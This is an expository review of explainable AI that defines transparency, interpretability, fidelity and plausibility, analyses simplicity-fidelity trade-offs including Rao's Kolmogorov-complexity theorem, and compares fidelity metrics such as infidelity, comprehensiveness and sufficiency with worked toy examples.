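# Transparency, interpretability and fidelity in explanations of deep models: the trade-offs and how they have been measured

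## What do transparency, interpretability and fidelity mean, and which of them conflict?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence try to show people why a computer model produced a particular result. This was fairly easy with early programs. MYCIN, a 1970s research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, used hand-written rules and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. Deep neural networks learn their behaviour from data and contain no such rules, so researchers have devised many ways of explaining them, along with some models that people can read directly.

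An explanation can be too complicated to follow, or easy to follow but wrong about the model. According to much of the literature, fixing one of these faults tends to worsen the other. Testing that claim requires distinguishing several terms that researchers often use loosely.

### Networks and explanations

A trained neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the entries on a loan form or the pixels of a photograph, into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results its layers compute for a particular input. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) report in *Explaining Explanations* that ResNet, a popular image-recognition network, has about 50 million weights and performs about ten billion operations to label a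 single picture.

ResNet is a classifier, which means it chooses among fixed labels. A bank's classifier might have only two, "approve" and "refuse". A generative model produces text, images or other data, so its outputs are not limited to a short list. Researchers sometimes look in either kind of network for a circuit, a small part that can carry out one behaviour on its own.

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers' mathematical definitions of the properties of explanations. They write an explanation of a model *f* as *E*(*f*), or as *E*(*f*, *x*) if it is about a single input *x*. Some explanations are functions that make predictions. The usual example is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the original model's outputs, such as a short decision tree. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence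 on the output. Other explanations consist of examples, such as past cases that resemble the present one.

Most of these are post-hoc explanations, made after training for a model that was not built to be read. If a model is simple enough to read, it is its own explanation, and *E*(*f*) = *f*.

### Lipton's distinction

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without defining the term. He divided interpretability into transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", and post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?"

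On his account, transparency can apply to a whole model, its parts or its training procedure. Simulatability means that a person could take the input and the weights and work through all of the model's calculations in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for patients above a certain blood pressure. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure behaves. For linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution.

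*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models under these three headings, but algorithmic transparency now means that the path from input to output is open to scrutiny. The meaning of simulatability has changed too, and many researchers now use the term for how well an observer can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. This tests the explanation but does not show how readable the model is.

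Under Lipton's scheme, no family of models is inherently transparent. No one can follow a linear model with thousands of inputs, and a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights that look meaningful can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

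### Four words and one refused loan

Transparency is how far someone can inspect and follow a model's own workings without a separate explanation. Interpretability is how easily a person can understand either a model or an explanation, so the term is unclear unless one says which. Fidelity, which many researchers call "faithfulness", is how accurately an explanation reflects the model it explains. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is true of the model. The contrast between fidelity and plausibility is central to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which found that many authors conflated the two.

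Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a loan because the applicant's debts recently jumped. The bank could send her a printout of every weight and operation in the network. This explanation has complete fidelity, but she can't understand it and has no reason to find it convincing. The bank could instead tell her that her surname begins with the wrong letter. She would understand this explanation, but it is false and she wouldn't believe it. Or the bank could send a long report full of risk jargon, signed by a professor, describing calculations the network never performed. This explanation has only plausibility, because she can't understand it but is impressed enough to accept the refusal.

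Transparency can also exist without the other properties. If the bank replaces the network with a one-page table of points, anyone can follow the model, but a careless clerk can still send out a letter that is garbled, unconvincing and wrong about how the points added up.

She should get a short, believable and true letter saying that her debts rose. But a letter that wrongly blamed her short employment history would be just as easy to read and believe.

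*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. If a network turns down a reliable borrower for a bad reason, an explanation with high fidelity will give that bad reason. Subhash and colleagues reject plausibility as a goal on similar grounds and class it as a "non-property". When a faithful explanation sounds absurd, it exposes a fault in the model.

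"Fidelity" also has other senses, some of which appear in papers about explanation. In work on image generators, it commonly means how realistic a picture is. Lipton writes of recovering an image "with high fidelity" from a network's internal representation, meaning that the result resembles the original photograph. *Hide-and-Seek* (2020) describes a method that hides parts of an image from a classifier, and reports a fidelity of 98.83 per cent on a set of handwritten digits. The baseline is the performance of the same classifier trained without any hiding, so the figure measures how much of that performance remains and does not directly measure whether an explanation is true to the model.

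Jacovi and Goldberg use "fidelity" more narrowly than most, for the rate at which a surrogate's outputs match the model's. Matching outputs are weaker evidence than they look, since two models could refuse the same applicants for different reasons. Tests of fidelity rest on assumptions, including one about whether to disregard that possibility.

### Three conflicts

People who speak of "the trade-off" in explainable AI may have any of three conflicts in mind.

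One conflict is between a model's transparency and its performance. The bank may fear that its table of points will misjudge more borrowers than the network did. Lipton argues that doctors might trust transparent models sooner, but that using them could hold back improvements in health care if less transparent models predict better. He also cites a case in which linear models came close to a neural network's performance only after people had heavily reworked the inputs, which made the linear models no longer decomposable. The bank would face this choice between models even if it never explained a decision.

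The conflict between an explanation's simplicity and its fidelity arises after a model has been chosen. Gilpin and colleagues point out that a perfectly complete explanation of a network always exists, because one can reveal all its operations and parameters. But that explanation would give a reader almost no understanding. ResNet has 50 million parameters and performs ten billion operations to process a single picture. At one per second, reading the parameters would take about nineteen months, and working through the operations would take more than three hundred years.

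The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a version of this problem in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile telephone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation, and that merely handing over an algorithm would not be concise and intelligible enough to count as one. It suggested that it could be appropriate to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is far easier to use than the algorithm, but it omits most of how the algorithm works.

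Subhash and colleagues attribute the tension to the model's complexity. A more faithful explanation comes closer to replicating the model, so it takes on more of what made the model unreadable. Explaining a single decision at a time, as the surrogate method LIME does, can reduce the tension. A model that people can read in full avoids it, because the model itself is then a faithful and simple explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Researchers had treated attention weights, which show how strongly a network draws on each word of a text, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their fidelity.

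Being convincing can also conflict with being true, but this conflict is different in kind because an explanation can be both. It arises when developers choose or train explanations by how people respond to them, since people can respond only to what they are shown. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, rely on the model at the right moments and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of fidelity altogether, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

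That rule seems right for measuring fidelity, though it doesn't show how to find out whether an explanation is useful. The stakes are clearest in their example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of the reasons for it. Newer methods carry the same risk. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models, one that turns a network's activations into text and one that turns the text back into activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description in which the model is deciding to soften bad news, which sounds highly plausible but could still be unfaithful.

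The three conflicts are easy to confuse. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks*, Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) observe that faithful explanations are often noisy and sometimes indecipherable, and infer that "transparency" is not the only quality worth pursuing. Their evidence is about the fidelity of explanations, but a few sentences later they use "transparency" for a property of models, reporting that it can compete with performance. A reader could therefore mistake evidence for one conflict as evidence for the other.

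### Frontiers, and what it takes to measure one

Gilpin and colleagues recommend judging an explanation method by its whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, their word for how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation. Suppose the bank fits decision trees as surrogates for its network. Trees with 4, 16 and 64 leaves (end points, each holding one answer) agree with the network on 80, 90 and 96 per cent of past applicants. If no available tree does better at any of these sizes, the three lie on what economists call a Pareto frontier, the set of best available compromises, where one quality can improve only if the other gets worse. A tree with 16 leaves and 85 per cent agreement is not on the frontier, because the bank could gain fidelity without giving up any simplicity.

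Measuring this trade-off requires a score for each of the two qualities and a setting that changes them, here the permitted number of leaves. Everything else has to stay fixed. If the bank retrained its network between fitting the small tree and the large one, agreement might rise only because the new network was easier to imitate. Comparing a decision tree with a heat map is also weak, because it gives two points and no setting that leads from one to the other.

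The scores cause more difficulty than the setting. The number of leaves is a proxy metric, an easily computed quantity that stands in for the one that matters, here the effort a person needs to understand the tree. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as that mental effort but find that the formulas in use measure various notions of size. Fidelity also needs proxies when the explanation is not a surrogate. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the proxies for language models rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

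There is some disagreement about whether fidelity is a matter of degree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a "non-negotiable" scientific requirement. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that any explanation short of the full model loses information, so strict fidelity is a "unicorn" and the practical question is how much is enough for a given use. Their view fits the bank's trees better. Even the largest tree differs from the network on 4 applicants in 100, but it may still be useful if the bank knows which applicants those are.

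A measured frontier also depends on which methods people have tried. A better fitting procedure might produce a 16-leaf tree that agrees with the network on 95 per cent of applicants, which would show that the old curve reflected the fitting procedure more than any limit on explanation. Showing that no tree of that size could do better requires a proof or an exhaustive search.

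## Must a simpler explanation be less faithful?

The bank could fit any number of trees and still not know whether a better one of the same size exists. Theorists have approached this problem by combining simplicity and fidelity in a single formula and asking how well the best possible explanation could do. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known formula of this kind as part of LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier.

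For an input *x*, LIME looks for the explanation *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the model, and *g* comes from a family of models that people might be able to read, such as linear models or decision trees. *L* measures how badly *g* approximates *f* near *x*, and π sets how much each nearby point counts. Ω penalises complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model.

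LIME estimates the local error without access to the model's internals. To explain how a classifier sorted a document, it deletes words at random, runs the classifier on each shortened document and fits a linear model to the resulting scores, using only which words remain as inputs. For images, it greys out patches instead. Each squared error gets a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from the original document and σ is a width that the user sets. A document at distance σ gets about 37 per cent of the full weight, and one twice as far away gets less than 2 per cent.

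Ribeiro and colleagues use the formula to cap complexity rather than trade it against error. Their Ω is zero for explanations of up to *K* words and infinite for longer ones, and they keep *K* constant. Finding the exact minimum is still intractable, so they pick *K* features with a standard regression method and then fit the weights. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a version that does trade error against complexity, using a number λ that multiplies the complexity term, and measures fidelity only on a stated "use set" of inputs.

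A larger budget doesn't always make an explanation faithful. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason. If a model's output is highly nonlinear even close to *x*, there may be no faithful linear explanation there. These limits come from the chosen family of explanations, and a richer family might not have them. A theorem about explanations in general has to cover every family.

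### A model small enough to check

Suppose a model takes three true-or-false inputs, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and answers "yes" exactly when *x*₁ is true and at least one of *x*₂ and *x*₃ is true. There are eight possible combinations of inputs, so one can compare every possible explanation with the model. Let the complexity of an explanation be the number of inputs it uses.

An explanation that uses no features must give the same answer for every input. The best such answer is "no", which agrees with the model on 5 of the 8 inputs. The rule "*x*₁" agrees on 7, failing only when *x*₁ is true and the other two features are false. The rule "*x*₁ and *x*₂" also agrees on 7, and no other two-feature rule does better. Only a rule that uses all three features agrees on all 8.

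So a simpler explanation can be just as faithful as a more complicated one, since going from two features to one doesn't reduce fidelity here. But no explanation with fewer than three features is perfectly faithful.

### Rao's theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) generalises this to any model by counting bits instead of features. Rao's measure is Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*(*g*), which counts the bits in the shortest program for computing a function *g*. Rao defines an explanation as any sufficiently simple function that takes the same inputs as the model and approximates its outputs.

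Rao then defines ε(*k*) as the smallest error that any explanation of complexity *k* or less can achieve. The dual quantity, κ(δ), is the smallest complexity that allows an error of δ or less. The two describe the same frontier, since ε(*k*) is at most δ exactly when *k* is at least κ(δ). In the three-input example, with complexity counted in features instead of bits, the smallest error is 3/8 with no features, 1/8 with one or two, and zero with three. Therefore κ(1/8) is one feature and κ(0) is three.

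The central theorem states that if *K*(*g*) is less than *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *g* and *f* give different outputs for at least one input. The constant *c* depends only on the machine that runs the programs.

An explanation that is simpler than the model by this margin must disagree with it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, however differently people built them. The shortest program for the explanation would then also be a program for the model, so the model's shortest program could not be longer than the explanation's. This contradicts the assumption that the explanation is simpler.

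### How much the theorem shows

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. It compares an explanation with the shortest program for the model, and the weight file that developers store may be far longer than that program. An explanation could therefore be a small fraction of the file's size and still match the network everywhere.

The theorem also guarantees only that a simpler explanation will disagree with the model on at least one input. A model might apply a one-line rule to every real loan application, but look up its answer in a vast table of random entries when the applicant's age is negative. The table makes the model's Kolmogorov complexity enormous. The one-line rule alone is much simpler and disagrees with the model on a huge number of inputs, but it matches the model for every real applicant.

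This model is also a counterexample to one of Rao's stronger claims, that any explanation simpler than the model must have some error on average over the data. The one-line rule is simpler than the model, and its average error is zero. Rao's proof assumes that the model has a short description made of a simple rule plus corrections for inputs outside the data, but those corrections can be arbitrarily long. The claim does hold for worst-case error, the largest error on any possible input.

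Rao tries to be more specific about the size of the error for particular kinds of model, with mixed success. A random yes-or-no function of *n* binary inputs amounts to a table of 2ⁿ unrelated answers. Rao claims that an explanation only slightly shorter than this table must get at least a quarter of the answers wrong. But a program that stores 60 per cent of the table and answers "no" to everything else would be wrong only about 20 per cent of the time. The proof's calculation supports the claim for explanations up to about 18 per cent of the table's length.

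Rao explains smooth models, whose output can't change faster than some fixed rate, by dividing the input space into a grid and giving one answer per cell. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the rate is 1 and the tolerated error is 0.1, a model with one input needs 5 cells and a model with ten needs about a trillion. Grids are therefore a bad way to explain models with many inputs, but other explanations may be much shorter. For example, a model that always returns the same number is smooth, and one line explains it however many inputs it has. Rao's lower bound on explanation length is meant to show that the rapid growth is unavoidable, but it fails for this constant model. Even if the bound held, it would only require the length to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

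The theorem is also hard to apply to a real network, because no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Any working program for the network gives an upper limit on its complexity. But showing that an explanation is too short to be perfectly faithful requires a lower limit, and nobody has a practical way to get a useful one for a trained network.

Program length is also a doubtful measure of how hard something is to understand. The code for a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data into a short fingerprint, fits on a few pages, but nobody can predict its output without running it. A telephone directory is long and hard to compress, but anyone can use it. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run, which matters a lot to a person following it by hand. Some researchers instead measure understanding by the length of a proof about the model.

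### What follows for regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. Rao argues that some models will be too complex for people to understand, so any explanation they can understand will contain errors, and these will stop being negligible as the gap in complexity between model and explanation grows.

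The last step doesn't follow, because Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one, which does not depend on the size of the gap. For a yes-or-no model, this distance is 1 whether the explanation fails on one input in a trillion or on all of them. For a model that outputs any real number between 0 and 1, it can be arbitrarily close to zero. The three-way conflict exists if "negligible error" means no wrong answer on any conceivable input, but few regulators would need to require that.

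Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain such a contradiction, because the system must have "sufficient transparency" and let users "interpret the system's output" while remaining accurate. Neither phrase, as Rao quotes it, requires a simple function that reproduces the system's answer to every input. The kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian telephone case isn't meant to replace the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

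Some of Rao's advice holds even without the impossibility claim. A law that set both a maximum length and a maximum error could be impossible to satisfy for some models. Rao recommends that rules specify their purpose, the inputs that matter for it, the tolerable error and the acceptable kinds of explanation. A regulator could test such a rule by fitting explanations to real systems, although failing to find a good one wouldn't prove that none exists.

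Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, reach a similar conclusion about governance through an inequality that also covers models with random outputs, such as chatbots and image generators. For an input *x* and a correct output *y*, the length of a completely faithful explanation plus a penalty that is small if the model gave *y* a high probability can't be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. This is because the explanation, along with a short code for picking out *y* from the model's predictions, amounts to such a program. If the correct outputs are complicated and the model predicts them well, the explanation has to be long.

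The inequality never requires an explanation to be much longer than the output itself, because a program can always just print *y*. It therefore places no real limit on explanations of a yes-or-no classifier, and it requires at most about a paragraph for a model that writes single paragraphs. Suzuki and Wang also leave partly faithful explanations to future work. They may be right that regulators should expect explanations to be incomplete, but their inequality gives little support for this when outputs are short.

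### Coverage

An explanation of one decision doesn't have to work for every input. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) treats "coverage", the range of inputs over which a surrogate is supposed to hold, as a third quantity alongside complexity and fidelity. A global explanation covers all inputs, and a local one covers only those near the case being explained.

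In the three-input example, the constant answer "no" always matches the model when *x*₁ is false. Someone whose application failed for that reason can have a completely faithful explanation that covers half of all inputs, although a perfect explanation of the whole model would need all three features. An explanation can also be limited to inputs that occur in the data. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ are always equal in practice, "*x*₁ and *x*₂" matches the model on all of those inputs. The table gives the best possible agreement in each case.

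| Inputs covered | No features | One feature | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| *x*₁ is false | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| *x*₁ is true | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| *x*₂ equals *x*₃ | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that reducing coverage improves the frontier, so that an explanation of the same complexity can be more faithful. The results in the table mostly support this, but with one feature, the best rule is right on 7 of 8 inputs overall and on only 3 of 4 where *x*₁ is true, because the smaller region leaves out the easy cases. Rao proves that local explanations are never worse on average than global ones, but the proof measures the largest error in a region, which can't increase when the region shrinks.

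To see how coverage affects an explanation, Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They drew circles of different sizes around one point, sampled 2,000 points inside each and fitted a linear classifier to the network's predictions. As the circles shrank, the classifier agreed better with the network, until the improvement levelled off. The weight on one of the two features also changed sign, from positive for the largest circle to negative for smaller ones. Readers of the wide and narrow explanations would therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether that feature counted in favour of a class, although each explanation was the linear fit for its own region.

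These toy experiments can't establish how often signs flip in large networks, but they show why an explanation should state its range. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting how the neighbourhood was chosen, the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit (which it calls "coverage"), and the places where local and global explanations disagree. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, instead uses "coverage" to mean whether everything that needs an explanation has one.

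An explanation that relies on patterns in the data can be wrong about a case that breaks them. If an applicant has *x*₁ and *x*₃ but not *x*₂, the rule "*x*₁ and *x*₂" predicts a refusal, but the model approves. Still, relying on patterns may greatly reduce the size needed. For smooth models, Rao finds that if data with 1,000 inputs vary in only about 10 independent ways, the size of the grid depends on the 10 and not on the 1,000.

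### Finding the smallest explanation

The table above came from checking every rule, which is impossible for a photograph with thousands of pixels. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, studied the problem of finding the smallest set of features enough to preserve a model's answer to one input. They borrowed the framework from the theory of data compression, where a shorter file usually means a less accurate copy.

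Their method keeps a set of features *S* fixed and replaces the others with random values. The distortion *D*(*S*) is half the average squared change in the model's score. The rate function *R*(ε) is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε, so it plays the same role as Rao's κ.

Suppose all three inputs in the example are true. If one keeps *x*₁ and sets each of the others by a separate coin toss, the model still answers "yes" three times out of four, and the distortion is 1/8. Keeping both *x*₁ and *x*₂ guarantees the answer and reduces the distortion to zero. But if a single coin toss sets both *x*₂ and *x*₃, keeping only *x*₁ preserves the answer just half the time, so the measured fidelity of the same explanation depends on how one fills in the missing features.

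Finding the smallest set is extremely hard in general. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that even deciding whether a set of a given size exists is complete for NP^PP, a class of problems that researchers believe to be much harder than the better-known class NP. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra feature, and checking even one set requires calculating what share of all possible combinations of values for the other features would leave the answer unchanged.

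Random sampling makes it manageable to check a set of features, if one accepts some uncertainty about borderline sets, but finding a small set remains hard. Keeping all *d* features gives a set at most *d* times larger than necessary. Wäldchen and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of *d*^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above zero, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

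This obstacle differs from Rao's, because a small and faithful explanation may exist even if no one can find it. It is also a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier than the circuits in the proof. Macdonald and colleagues turned to an approximate method that gives each feature a relevance score between 0 and 1 and minimises the distortion plus λ times the sum of the scores. They reported that it beat established methods on two image datasets, particularly when explanations had to be sparse, though there are other ways to score such a comparison.

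### Fidelity by a chosen measure

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, define faithfulness relative to an error measure and a tolerance, both chosen by the person who wants the explanation. An explanation is faithful if each part of the model it describes can be reconstructed from it to within that tolerance. The measure might count errors only on naturally occurring inputs, or it might also count errors under deliberate changes to the network's internal workings. Among the explanations that meet the tolerance, one should prefer the simplest. This reverses the approach of LIME, which limits complexity and minimises error.

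Requiring every part of an explanation to match the model is stricter than comparing only their outputs, because it excludes explanations that produce the model's answers through a different process.

Gauderis and colleagues also show how to simplify a model's description without losing fidelity. Their example is a small linear classifier that uses 64 input features to score two animals and two colours. Written as a single block of 256 weights, it takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into connected parts reduces this to 1,824 bits, but the part that identifies colours still receives information meant for identifying animals. Removing that needless connection brings the total to 1,744 bits, 17 per cent less than the original, without changing the classifier's outputs. This is consistent with Rao's theorem, because the original description wasn't the shortest.

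A shorter description may still be harder to read, so they separately count the bits needed to relate each part to ideas a person already has. Rewriting the model improves the explanation only if it shortens the description by more bits than it adds to this second count. They prove that compression always helps if the coding scheme gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier for people to interpret. The bit counts for the animal classifier can't show whether a particular scheme does this, because that depends on what people find easy to interpret.

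## How is fidelity measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers can measure a surrogate's fidelity by counting how often its predictions match the model's. Feature attributions and lists of highlighted words don't make predictions, so researchers usually change or delete an input, such as an applicant's debts, and see what happens to the model's output, such as a refusal. Many scores are based on this idea, and they can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

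### Three measures

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity for feature attributions. Let φ be the list of numbers that an explanation gives to the features, and let *I* be a change that the tester subtracts from the input *x*. The explanation predicts that the output will fall by φ·*I*, which is each feature's number times the change in that feature, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

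infidelity = E[(φ·*I* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²]

E means the average over all the changes the tester chooses to try. Lower infidelity is better, and an explanation with zero infidelity exactly predicts the effect of each of these changes.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to rationales, which are sets of words or other features that an explanation names as important. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for models that classify text. Here *f* is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, and *R* is the rationale:

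comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *R*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*R* alone)

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence when the named words are removed, and low on sufficiency, despite the name, because the model stays confident when it sees only those words. To score an attribution, one takes its top-ranked words as the rationale. *ERASER* also has a version that averages the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

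For seven datasets, *ERASER* reports these averages for three ways of ranking words: attention weights, gradients (how fast the output changes as an input changes) and LIME. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree on the best method for every dataset, which is LIME on six and gradients on the other. But on five of the seven, they disagree about whether gradients or attention weights are better. For film reviews, gradients have the better comprehensiveness, 0.142 against 0.129, and attention has the better sufficiency, 0.097 against 0.112. Most of these gaps are small. LIME may have an advantage because, like both measures, it works by deleting words.

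### How a ranking reverses

Suppose a model has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and its score is

0.6·max(*x*₁, *x*₂) + 0.4·*x*₃

The input is (1, 1, 1), so the score is 1, and removing a feature means setting it to 0. One explanation names only *x*₁. With *x*₁ alone, the score is 0.6, so sufficiency is 0.4. Removing *x*₁ leaves the score at 1 because *x*₂ takes its place, so comprehensiveness is 0. Another explanation names only *x*₃. With *x*₃ alone, the score is 0.4, so sufficiency is 0.6. Removing *x*₃ lowers the score to 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0.4.

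Sufficiency therefore ranks *x*₁ higher, while comprehensiveness ranks *x*₃ higher. Both rankings are correct, because *x*₁ can support more of the score by itself but *x*₃ is the one the model can't replace.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two measures rank-non-equivalent if they can put the same two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. One example with no ties on either measure is enough to prove this. Using a model with four inputs and three competing attributions, they proved that every pair among infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness is rank-non-equivalent. Each measure ranked a different attribution first, and the attribution with a perfect infidelity of zero came last on both other measures. The model isn't unusual, since switching on a feature never lowers its score.

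Infidelity can also rank the same two attributions differently depending on how many features the tester removes at once. In the three-input model, removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.4, so the attribution (0, 0, 0.4) has an infidelity of 0 and (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has 0.06. Removing all three at once lowers the score by 1. The first attribution predicts a drop of only 0.4 and has an infidelity of 0.36, while the second predicts the full drop and has an infidelity of 0.

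Yeh and colleagues proved a general version of this. The gradient scores best when the tester makes tiny changes to single features. Occlusion, which gives each feature the drop that follows its removal, scores best when the tester removes whole features one at a time. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, score best when the tester removes random groups of features, with weights that force an exact match when all features are removed. Infidelity does unite these methods in one framework, as Yeh and colleagues claim, but the tester's choice of changes largely determines which method scores best.

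### Three choices in every score

According to Shanklin and colleagues, a fidelity score of this kind depends on three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), what counts as a good response to each (the assessment), and how to combine the assessments into one number (the aggregation). They rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

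Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the rationale is removed from the input, so it involves only one comparison. Infidelity is the average squared error between the predicted and actual changes in score, over a set of input changes the tester chooses. Faithfulness correlation is the correlation between the predicted and actual drops in score when random groups of features are deleted. An attribution whose values are all ten times too large has the same correlation as a correctly scaled one, but much worse infidelity. This difference matters if readers will treat the values as amounts rather than only as a ranking.

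### What the tests take for granted

A fidelity test has to compare an explanation with the model's reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions researchers make to get around this.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It lets people judge a surrogate by its agreement with the model it explains. It also lets them reject an explanation method that gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. Both uses are unreliable if models can make the same predictions for different reasons.

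The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. A faithful explanation should then barely change when the input barely changes. Yeh and colleagues measure this with sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a small distance of the input. An explanation that is the same for every input has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but is useless, so low sensitivity can't be the only goal. They found that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually improved both its sensitivity and its infidelity, unless they averaged too much.

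Deletion tests depend on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. If contributions add up, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can never disagree. Everything that the named features don't contribute must come from the rest, so the two scores always sum to the same total, and when one rises the other falls. The three-input model breaks the assumption because the value of *x*₁ depends on whether *x*₂ is present. A conflict between the two scores is therefore a sign that features interact, although agreement doesn't prove that they don't.

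A result in *ERASER* supports Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that human judgement should play no part in these tests. On a dataset of medical trial reports, attention weights matched the passages that annotators had marked far better than the other methods did, with a score of 0.506 against 0.016 or less. But deleting the words with the most attention did not, on average, reduce the model's confidence. Comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for words chosen at random.

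### Inputs the model never saw

A sentence missing a fifth of its words is unlike the training data, as is a photograph with a grey patch. If the model becomes less confident, it may have lost information it needed, or the drop may only be due to the unfamiliar input, which researchers call a perturbation artefact.

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, tried to measure how large these artefacts are. They blurred the pixels that each explanation method ranked highest and tracked how quickly the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell. A heavier blur removes more information but makes the picture less natural, so they chose a blur just strong enough to bring accuracy to zero when it covered the whole image.

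They then blurred the lowest-ranked pixels first. Artefacts can cause at most all of the accuracy loss in this version, so that loss is an upper limit on their effect. They then repeated both orders using rankings from other, randomly chosen pictures. A borrowed ranking should contain no information about which pixels matter, so any difference between the two orders should come from artefacts. Adding this difference to the first upper limit gives an upper limit on the effect of artefacts in the original test.

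The fidelity scores (multiplied by 100) come from tests that blurred up to 20 per cent of the pixels. The real effect of lost information lies between the score and the score minus the limit.

| Method | Fidelity score | Limit on artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Plain gradients | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Random order | 2.1 | 0.8 |

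None of these ranges overlap, so the artefacts were too small to change the order. With up to 40 per cent of the pixels blurred, SmoothGrad and its squared version were too close to separate. The test covers only one network and one kind of blur. It also assumes that a borrowed ranking causes as many artefacts as a picture's own, which might not be true if a method's rankings follow the outlines of objects.

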